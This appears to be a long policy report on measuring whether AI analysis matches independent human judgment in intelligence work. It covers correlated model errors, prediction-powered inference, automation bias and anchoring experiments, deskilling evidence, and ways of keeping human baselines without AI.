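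*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models. It cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everybody wrong at once. The human figure comes from other studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A correlation that high would make a second model a weak check. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the second model would disagree with 90 percent of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.77, it would disagree with only about 21 percent. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors. Disagreement between models is still a useful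 sign that a case is difficult, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Correcting many AI judgments with a few human ones

Sometimes an agency needs an overall figure more than the individual answers. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 field reports and finds that 30 percent mention food shortages. People then check a random sample of 200. The AI found shortages in 60 of these reports and people found them in 52, so the human rate is 4 percentage points lower. Subtracting this difference from the AI's overall figure gives an estimate of 26 percent.

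This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the AI works. For an average, the formula is

estimate = (average AI answer on all reports) + (average of human answer − AI answer on the checked reports)

where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. The uncertainty depends on how much the differences vary. If the AI alone found shortages in 20 of the 200 reports, and people alone found them in 12, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The standard error is 0.4 / √200, or 0.028, and the 95 percent interval is 26 percent plus or minus about 5.5 points.

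The AI's 10,000 judgments improved this estimate only about as much as having people check another 40 reports would have. The 200 human answers alone would have given 26 percent, plus or minus 6.1 points. If the AI and people had disagreed on 4 percent of the checked reports instead of 16 percent, the interval from combining their answers would have been about half as wide.

If the AI is poor enough, the original method can do worse than the human answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the AI's answers by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the AI. In the example, the best weight is about 0.58, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 4.8 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any weight fixed in advance, the estimate remains unbiased even if the AI is biased.

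The analysts must check a random sample. If they checked only the 32 disputed reports, they would find a human rate 25 points below the AI's, and subtracting that difference would give an estimate of 5 percent. An audit that deliberately checks more disputed cases than agreed ones has to weight each group by its share of all cases.

The method also treats the human answers as correct, so the 26 percent estimates what people would have found, mistakes included, if they had read all 10,000 reports. That is the right quantity to estimate when claiming that the total matches what careful analysts would find, provided that the checkers worked as carefully as those analysts. The correction doesn't make the AI's individual answers any more reliable. People would still find no food shortage in about a third of the reports the AI flagged, and the correction can't identify which ones.

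## Do people's conclusions move toward the AI's once they see it?

The correction for the food-shortage reports works only if the people who check the sample have not seen the AI's answers. Suppose they had seen the AI's answer beside each report and agreed with it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The gap between the AI's rate and theirs would shrink from 4 points to 2, and the estimate for all 10,000 reports would rise from 26 to 28 percent. The margin of error would also shrink, from about 5.5 points to about 4, so the estimate would look more precise even though it was further from what people would have found on their own.

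If analysts see the AI's output first, their agreement with it doesn't show that they would have reached the same conclusion on their own. This problem affects every test of whether AI analysis matches human analysis.

### Labels made with suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 online workers made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose which of 20 themes it mentioned, such as mistrust of vaccines. A theme counted if at least three people chose it.

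Some workers had no help. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, but did no better on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

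Without help, the majority of workers gave 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, they gave 81 to 87 percent. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions about vaccination on data, rose from 4 to 19. A researcher studying people's personal motives for getting vaccinated would have ranked that theme last using the labels given without help, but tied for second using the labels given with suggestions.

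Schroeder and colleagues then graded the model against both sets of labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also gave, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model also gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model attaches a label to 20 excerpts, and people who haven't seen its suggestions attach the label to 10, including six of the model's 20. Precision is 0.3, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.40. If people who had seen the suggestions attached the label to 18 excerpts, including 16 of the model's 20, F1 would be 0.84, even though the model's answers hadn't changed.

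In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had read its suggestions. The largest gain for a single theme was from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama 3.1's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

These workers may have been easy to sway because they weren't specialists and agreed only weakly or moderately with one another to begin with. The suggestions may also have reminded them of themes they had overlooked. The study had no separate ground truth, so we can't tell whether the labels got better or worse. Either way, a tester who used the assisted labels would have greatly overstated how well the model matched people's unassisted judgments.

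### Four policy experts

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found a similar effect among specialists, in a task closer to an intelligence analyst's. Four experts in international policy read interviews about AI policy in India and assigned topics to each paragraph from a list of 20. Each expert worked on one interview alone and on another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement with the model averaged 43.9 percent without suggestions and 71.5 percent with them. These figures are Cohen's kappa written as percentages, not raw agreement. The change varied a good deal between experts:

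| Expert | Kappa with the model, working alone | Kappa with the model, after seeing suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Choi and colleagues report a p-value far below one in a billion, but their test treats 176 paragraphs as independent. With only four experts and four interviews, the true uncertainty is much larger. The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, which may mean they read less carefully.

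An earlier stage of the study suggests that seeing an AI's output can also affect which issues analysts raise. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics from scratch and ended with 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended with 12, mostly by merging or deleting its topics. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that the model had missed. One of these was policing and surveillance, which experts strongly defended. If all four had started from the model's list, they might not have thought of it. But with two people in each group, the difference between the groups could also be due to personal style.

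### Weight on advice

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves with the weight on advice:

weight = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

An analyst who starts at 40 percent, sees an AI estimate of 80 percent and settles on 60 percent has given the AI's advice a weight of (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means the analyst adopted it. The weight is negative if the analyst moved away from the advice, and undefined if the two agreed from the start.

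A weight of 0.5 halves the apparent difference between analysts and an AI. If their estimates differed by 16 points on average before the analysts saw the AI's, they would differ by 8 afterward. The AI could then pass a test that allows a difference of up to 10 points, when it should have failed.

People often move partway toward an AI's estimate once they see it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. In a statistical model of their second answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found similar weights in a forecasting experiment, 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Rosbach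 and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way toward advice on average.

The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

h² / (h² + a²)

where h is the typical size of the analyst's errors and a that of the AI's, both measured as standard deviations. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the analyst is typically off by 20 missiles and the AI by 10, it is 0.8. A measured weight of 0.5 could therefore be too high, too low or exactly right.

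### Anchoring, deference or learning?

An analyst might move halfway to an AI's answer for any of three reasons:

- **Anchoring:** the number pulls on the analyst's estimate, and would do so even if it were arbitrary.
- **Deference to machines:** the analyst accepts the answer because a machine produced it, and stops looking for evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias.
- **Reasonable learning:** the analyst treats the answer as evidence and moves as far as the AI's reliability justifies.

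People can anchor on information that doesn't come from a computer. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the information judges received first influenced the sentences they gave. They also cite a study of law-enforcement staff who stuck to the first map an algorithm produced, even after researchers repeatedly suggested considering alternatives. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions had a strong effect even when the form didn't mention AI, so deference to machines probably wasn't the main cause there.

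One way to isolate deference is to change the label on the same advice. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, did this in one of a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in all. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, saw another answer, and could then change their own. This is how often they switched when the other answer disagreed with theirs:

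| Source of the other answer | Described as AI | Described as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Human | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Telling people that an answer came from an AI roughly doubled or tripled how often they switched answers, regardless of who had actually given it. In a separate experiment, people who saw no other answer changed theirs only 4 percent of the time, so reconsidering alone explains little of the switching.

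Moving toward a better-informed source is often rational. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a factory makes weapons, then sees that an AI has answered yes. The AI is right 70 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Its yes is therefore 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the factory makes weapons as if it doesn't. The analyst's odds should rise from 0.67 to 1.56, which is a probability of 61 percent, so moving to 60 percent would be almost exactly right.

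The calculation assumes that the AI is drawing on evidence the analyst hasn't already counted, and that the analyst knows how reliable the AI is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an algorithm's advice, concludes that people may not treat advice from an opaque algorithm as evidence of a known strength, which suggests that the second assumption may often fail.

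People can also move too little toward an AI's conclusions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them on one measure. Seeing its output didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. When an AI is consistently more accurate, experts who overrule it can make the final answers worse.

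But even if analysts are right to change their minds, their new agreement isn't evidence that the AI matches what they would conclude on their own. Suppose they and an AI agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. After seeing the AI's answers, the analysts switch on 10 of the other 20, correctly in seven cases and wrongly in three. Their accuracy rises by 4 points and their agreement with the AI rises to 90 percent. The AI has helped them, but it still matched only 80 percent of the conclusions they reached without it. The 90 percent figure instead supports the claim that analysts accept the AI's conclusions once they have seen them.

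### Planting wrong advice

To test whether people follow advice because it is good, experimenters can make some of it wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of each group consulted the advice. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent.

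The trial shows that flawed AI advice is worse than sound advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below that baseline.

Experience gives some protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. An AI that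 made the same mistakes as the suggestions would have seemed to agree closely with the inexperienced readers.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For the first four, some had a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. This is how often the chatbots persuaded people:

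| | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted the bad adviser at least as much as the good one. In the first experiment, which included feedback, the chatbot was no better at persuading students of true answers than of false ones. Students' accuracy on the final question was 51 percent before the conversation and 47 percent after.

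The design favored the chatbot in some ways. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible, the questions were hard, and in the first experiment the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. Analysts with days to check an AI's argument might be harder to persuade. But they often work without feedback, because many of their conclusions are confirmed only months later, if ever.

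### Does the movement improve accuracy?

When the correct answers are known, a tester can count how many changes fixed errors and how many introduced them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had some doctors answer written cases alone and then revise their answers after seeing an AI's. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, which fits reasonable learning better than blind deference.

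Whether moving toward the AI's answer makes people more accurate can depend on the measure. Rosbach and colleagues also looked at whether each estimate of tumor cells fell above or below 25 percent, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 67 of 560 assessments, people switched to the AI's side of the threshold, correcting an error in 29 cases and making a new one in 38. Yet their estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

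Both results can hold at once. Suppose the true figure is 30 percent and a pathologist first says 50, which is on the correct side of the threshold. The AI says 20, and the pathologist settles on 24. The error has fallen from 20 points to 6, but the estimate is now on the wrong side. Some of the 67 changes may also have been unrelated to the AI, since people often give different answers when they judge the same image twice, and the study had no comparison group that judged the images twice without AI.

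Some experiments detect no movement. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the notes were equivalent. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones, but neither kind changed how they donated money. A tester therefore can't measure an AI's influence by asking people how convincing they found it.

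### Influence on the next question

An AI can also affect the answers people give before they see its answer to the same question. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, exactly half of the groups of faces were more sad, but the first 50 participants called 53 percent of them sad. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this small bias and called 65 percent sad. New participants then worked with the AI, giving their own answer on every trial before seeing the AI's.

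Before they worked with the AI, these participants called 49.9 percent of the groups of faces sad. By the last block of trials, they called 61.4 percent sad in their first answers. They had picked up the AI's bias and applied it even before seeing its answer. People who worked with human partners showed no such shift.

This kind of learning can make people more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased by a similar relative amount, but they believed it had influenced them less than the accurate one had.

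Participants judged faces they saw for only half a second, so analysts who reason for days may not drift in the same way. If they do, analysts who have used an AI for months will agree with it more than they once would have, even on questions they answer before seeing its conclusion. If an agency then retrained the AI on their answers, agreement could rise with each round without the analysts or the AI becoming more accurate. Comparing these analysts with others who don't use AI would reveal the drift, if such analysts can still be found.

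### Which remedies work?

Having analysts answer before they see the AI's analysis is the most useful remedy for testing, because it preserves their independent judgment, but it doesn't clearly improve their final answers. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better than those who answered first.

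A tester should also run the AI separately, without showing it the analyst's answer. In a sample of 58 cases from the same trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had answered first, but 3 percent of the time when the AI had answered first. This happened even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answers.

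Delaying the AI's answer prevents people from copying it, but doesn't stop their judgments from drifting toward the AI's. In the experiment with moving dots, people had to decide how much weight to give the algorithm before its answer appeared, and they still picked up its bias over time. Giving people longer to decide slightly reduces their reliance on the AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.54 with a ten-second countdown and 0.48 without one.

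*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot was much more persuasive when it could argue its case in conversation than when it only stated its answer. Showing counterarguments is more promising in principle, but there is less evidence about it. Everett and colleagues' system listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis, but both groups of doctors had access to the lists, so the trial can't show whether they helped.

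Warnings and training didn't solve the problem either. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to use AI critically.

Feedback had the clearest effect in these experiments, reducing the always-wrong chatbot's success from 48 to 21 percent. An agency could provide it by having analysts practice with the AI on archive questions with known outcomes, including some that the AI gets wrong. But those analysts would also become familiar with the AI's reasoning, so the agency should use other people for the independent judgments in its tests.

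## Can independent human judgment be kept available for comparison?

Analysts who can provide independent human judgment may become hard to find. Once a profession uses AI every day, people hired to work without it may use it secretly, turn the work down, or do it less well than they once did.

### Secret use of AI

The first measurements of language model use came from crowd workers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write summaries. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program that classified the text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

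Later estimates vary with the platform. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and recorded what people copied and pasted (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected AI use by 4 of 50 people (8 percent) on Prolific, a platform geared toward academic research, and by 41 of 49 (83.7 percent) on Mechanical Turk. All four people suspected on Prolific said they had not used AI, and nobody knows for certain who did.

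The method mainly catches people who paste in an AI's text. It would miss an analyst who asked a chatbot for its view and then wrote it up in their own words, which is the case that matters most for an equivalence claim. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) has the same weakness. It reports that a detection program classed all 456 comments from its Prolific respondents as human-written. But in a survey of about 800 Prolific users, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work.

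Researchers may use AI to answer surveys, as some of the crowd workers they hire do. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowd workers' use of AI. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, though nobody had told them not to.

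Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that requests and obstacles such as disabling pasting cut AI use by about half, from around 30 percent. But people who were asked not to use AI also wrote summaries with fewer essential keywords. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Neither study tested professional analysts, who have more to lose if caught and whom an agency can supervise more closely.

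### Turning down work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays experienced software developers to work on their own projects and decides at random whether they may use AI for each task (METR, 2026). In its first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. When it began a second study that August, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

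METR repeated its study and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, but it considers the new results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or left out tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, and the missing developers and tasks are probably the ones for which AI helps most. METR thinks this affected a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* exaggerated the problem by reporting that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused.

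The same kind of selection could distort a human baseline. Suppose an AI agrees with analysts on 90 percent of 60 routine questions and 70 percent of 40 difficult ones, which is 82 percent overall. If the analysts hold back half of the routine questions because they don't want to do them without AI, agreement falls to 79 percent, although neither the AI nor the analysts have changed. Giving everyone a fixed list of questions would prevent this, but analysts could still decline to take part.

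### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The software switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. This is how often they found at least one adenoma:

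| Period | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors or other differences between patients could still have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. If the only change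 had been a loss of unaided skill, detection with AI should not have fallen. The last row of the table shows that it was also lower than before, though that difference could be due to chance.

Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after. With about 1,000 examinations in each period, these figures don't rule out a real fall of almost 5 points. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a center that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, where detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues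 point out that doctors may improve with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the loss may be temporary. If so, an agency could have analysts work without AI for a few weeks before they supply a baseline. But colonoscopy depends on spotting shapes on a screen, and skill at weighing evidence may not recover in the same way.

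Experiments on reasoning have been much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning after the first 12. On the last three problems, the people who had used GPT-5 did worse and were less persistent than those who had worked alone throughout. But those who had worked alone had also just had more practice, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

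An agency can't judge its analysts' unaided skill from the reports they write with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well they did after it was removed.

### Analysts who never learn to work alone

New analysts who learn their work with AI may never develop the skill to do it unaided. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new, some of them with AI. Those who had used AI scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it.

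Other trials have found the opposite. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial of 211 people where access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The form of help seems to matter. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, an ordinary chatbot improved their practice work in mathematics by 48 percent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support claiming that AI either improves or harms skills across whole populations.

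Some intelligence professionals have warned of similar problems, without measuring them. Deborah Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that writing with AI can reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn judgment, and may push analysts toward the most common interpretation. Baxter, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, expects reliance on AI to make analysts less rigorous over time, but thinks governments can't ignore the tools because other countries will use them.

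Justin Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, made a broader argument in *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in the CIA's journal in September 2026. He argues that systems that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. The introduction discusses digital systems in general, not AI specifically. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely produce immediate errors. If he is right, an agency that waited for visible mistakes would notice the decline too late to record what its analysts could do before it.

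### Sources written by AI

Even analysts who never use AI may read text that it wrote. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection program found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on 10 percent of 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026, and on more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release.

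The rate was only about 1 percent on .edu and .gov sites. Some of those pages are probably false alarms, since the program also flagged about half a percent of pages on such sites in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The study counted webpages without weighting them by readership, so it doesn't show how often analysts read AI-written text. Intercepted messages and satellite images may be less affected. But if an analyst and an AI rely on the same false AI-written article, a test will count their shared mistake as agreement.

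### Four ways to keep a baseline

**Sealed first judgments.** Before opening the AI's conclusion, analysts could file their own in a form that nobody can change later. Allowing ten minutes per question would save time but produce only fast judgments. A slow judgment takes as long as the full analysis, so an agency that writes 1,000 assessments a year might collect sealed judgments for a random 100 of them. At two days each, that would take 200 analyst-days. Analysts may also try less hard if they know that AI help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers were worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. A sealed answer also can't show whether the analyst has lost skill, gradually adopted the AI's way of thinking, or consulted a chatbot on a phone.

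The agency could instead assign some cases at random to analysts who get no AI help at any stage, much as the Polish centers did by date. This stops analysts from choosing which cases to do alone. These cases take longer, though, and if AI improves analysis, some readers will get worse reports.

Random assignment also can't detect a decline that affects all the analysts. In the Polish study, detection with AI on was 2.9 points higher than with it off, but 3.1 points lower than before the doctors had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits because exposure to AI had made the doctors worse without it. If the same happened in an agency, an AI could come to match the agency's analysts partly because they were getting worse.

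To detect such a decline, the agency would have to give analysts equally difficult questions every year and compare the results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 74 percent between two years, it would need about 770 answers in each year. At two days per answer, that is 1,540 analyst-days a year.

A permanent team could keep practicing analysis without AI. Twelve people working 220 days a year could answer 440 questions a year if three of them spent two days each on every question. The agency could use their reports, so it would lose only the extra work they might have done with AI. Recruitment could be difficult, as it was for METR, and volunteers might be unusually suspicious of AI. Assigning new recruits to the team at random would reduce that bias. But members could still use AI at home and read AI-written sources at work. After several years apart,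 their methods might also differ from other analysts' for reasons unrelated to AI.

Archived analyses written before AI tools existed can't have been influenced by them. Using these analyses costs less than commissioning new ones, although someone has to reconstruct which documents the analysts had and remove later information. An archive may preserve only the final reviewed conclusion, which wouldn't show how far individual analysts disagreed. Like the superforecasters' predictions from 2024, archived analyses also become more dated with each new model.

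A more serious problem is that the AI's training data probably includes news of what happened next, even if it contains no secret reports. A fair archive question needs an analysis from before analysts used AI and an outcome from after the model's training data ends. The gap between those dates keeps growing. A 2021 forecast about 2030 would meet both conditions, but a current model would have been trained on several years of events that the analysts could not have foreseen in full. A tester can ask the AI the questions without the documents to check whether it can answer them from its training data. Even if it does badly, adding the documents might still trigger answers from that data.

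Of these options, the most useful combination is probably to have analysts work on a random set of cases without AI and take a yearly test of their unaided skill. The yearly test could reveal a decline that the random cases would miss. Neither would solve the problem of AI-written sources, so some questions should come with a fixed set of documents whose origin the agency knows.

### Is unaided judgment worth keeping?

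The argument against all this expense is that unaided judgment may become irrelevant, just as people rarely check a spreadsheet by redoing its calculations by hand. If all analysts use AI, the comparison that matters in practice is between AI alone and the best team of people and AI. One developer in METR's study compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that US intelligence agencies designed their professional standards for a world of scarce, secret information, and that following them could become a "backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". The article is about analytic methods in general, but the same criticism could apply to an agency that maintained an unaided team out of habit.

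The argument is strong for questions with known answers, because a tester can score the AI, the analysts and the combined team against those answers instead of treating the unaided analysts as the standard. Matching the unaided analysts would also be a poor goal if they are much less accurate than the AI, as the generalist physicians were in Microsoft's study.

The case for letting people stop practicing unaided judgment is weaker when nobody can establish the right answer independently. People could safely give up mental arithmetic because there are other ways to check a sum. A human–AI team is a poor check on the AI because the team's conclusions may include the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and a team that starts from its answers corrects five of the errors and changes nothing else. The AI agrees with the team on 95 questions, although it was right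 on only 80. Giving the team a different AI would help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

An agency could still decide that the best human–AI team is the right standard for its work. But it would then be testing a different claim, and a good result wouldn't show that careful analysts would have reached the same conclusions on their own.

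## How can analysis be tested when no outcome settles the question?

Independent human judgments are hardest to replace on questions that no later event will answer in time to be useful, if at all. Governments ask analysts why a leader dismissed a general, whether a war would have started without a blockade, how powerful a country will be in 2060, and whether a policy is worth its risks. Forecasting tournaments can't score answers to these questions. Testers can instead grade how the analysis was done, give people more time, have non-experts work with an AI while experts check the results, or extrapolate from questions that have outcomes.

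### Grading the process

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Congress created it in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards. A report should:

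- describe the quality of its sources
- explain its uncertainties
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgments
- consider alternatives
- be relevant to its readers
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use visual material where it helps

The office grades a sample of each agency's reports against these standards on a four-point scale. Bishop (2024) writes in *Benchmarking Best Practices* that good analysis must follow the standards, but that following them is not enough to make analysis good.

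Using such grades to test an AI assumes that good methods usually lead to correct conclusions. Graders can't confirm this with the accuracy standard, because the directive lets them assess accuracy only "when all necessary information is available", which may never happen for questions about a leader's motives. Two reports could both earn full marks on the other eight standards even if one explained a missile test as domestic politics and the other as a warning to a neighbor.

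Graders also need to agree on what good work looks like. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of the nine standards. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for a single grader, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of all 15. The graders were humanities postgraduates with two hours of training, so professional evaluators might do better. But real problems are harder than these, which contained all the information needed to solve them.

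Researchers have begun to apply the standards to AI. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study in which John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's scale and compared them with human analysts. The models were best at considering alternatives, being relevant and making arguments. They were weak at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments. Newer models may have improved, but a reader could easily miss these weaknesses in a well-argued report.

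*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) illustrates how to separate facts from judgments. If a surveillance team sees a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street, an AI should report those facts and cite the source before calling the driving evasive. A reviewer can check whether the AI did this without knowing whether the suspect is a spy.

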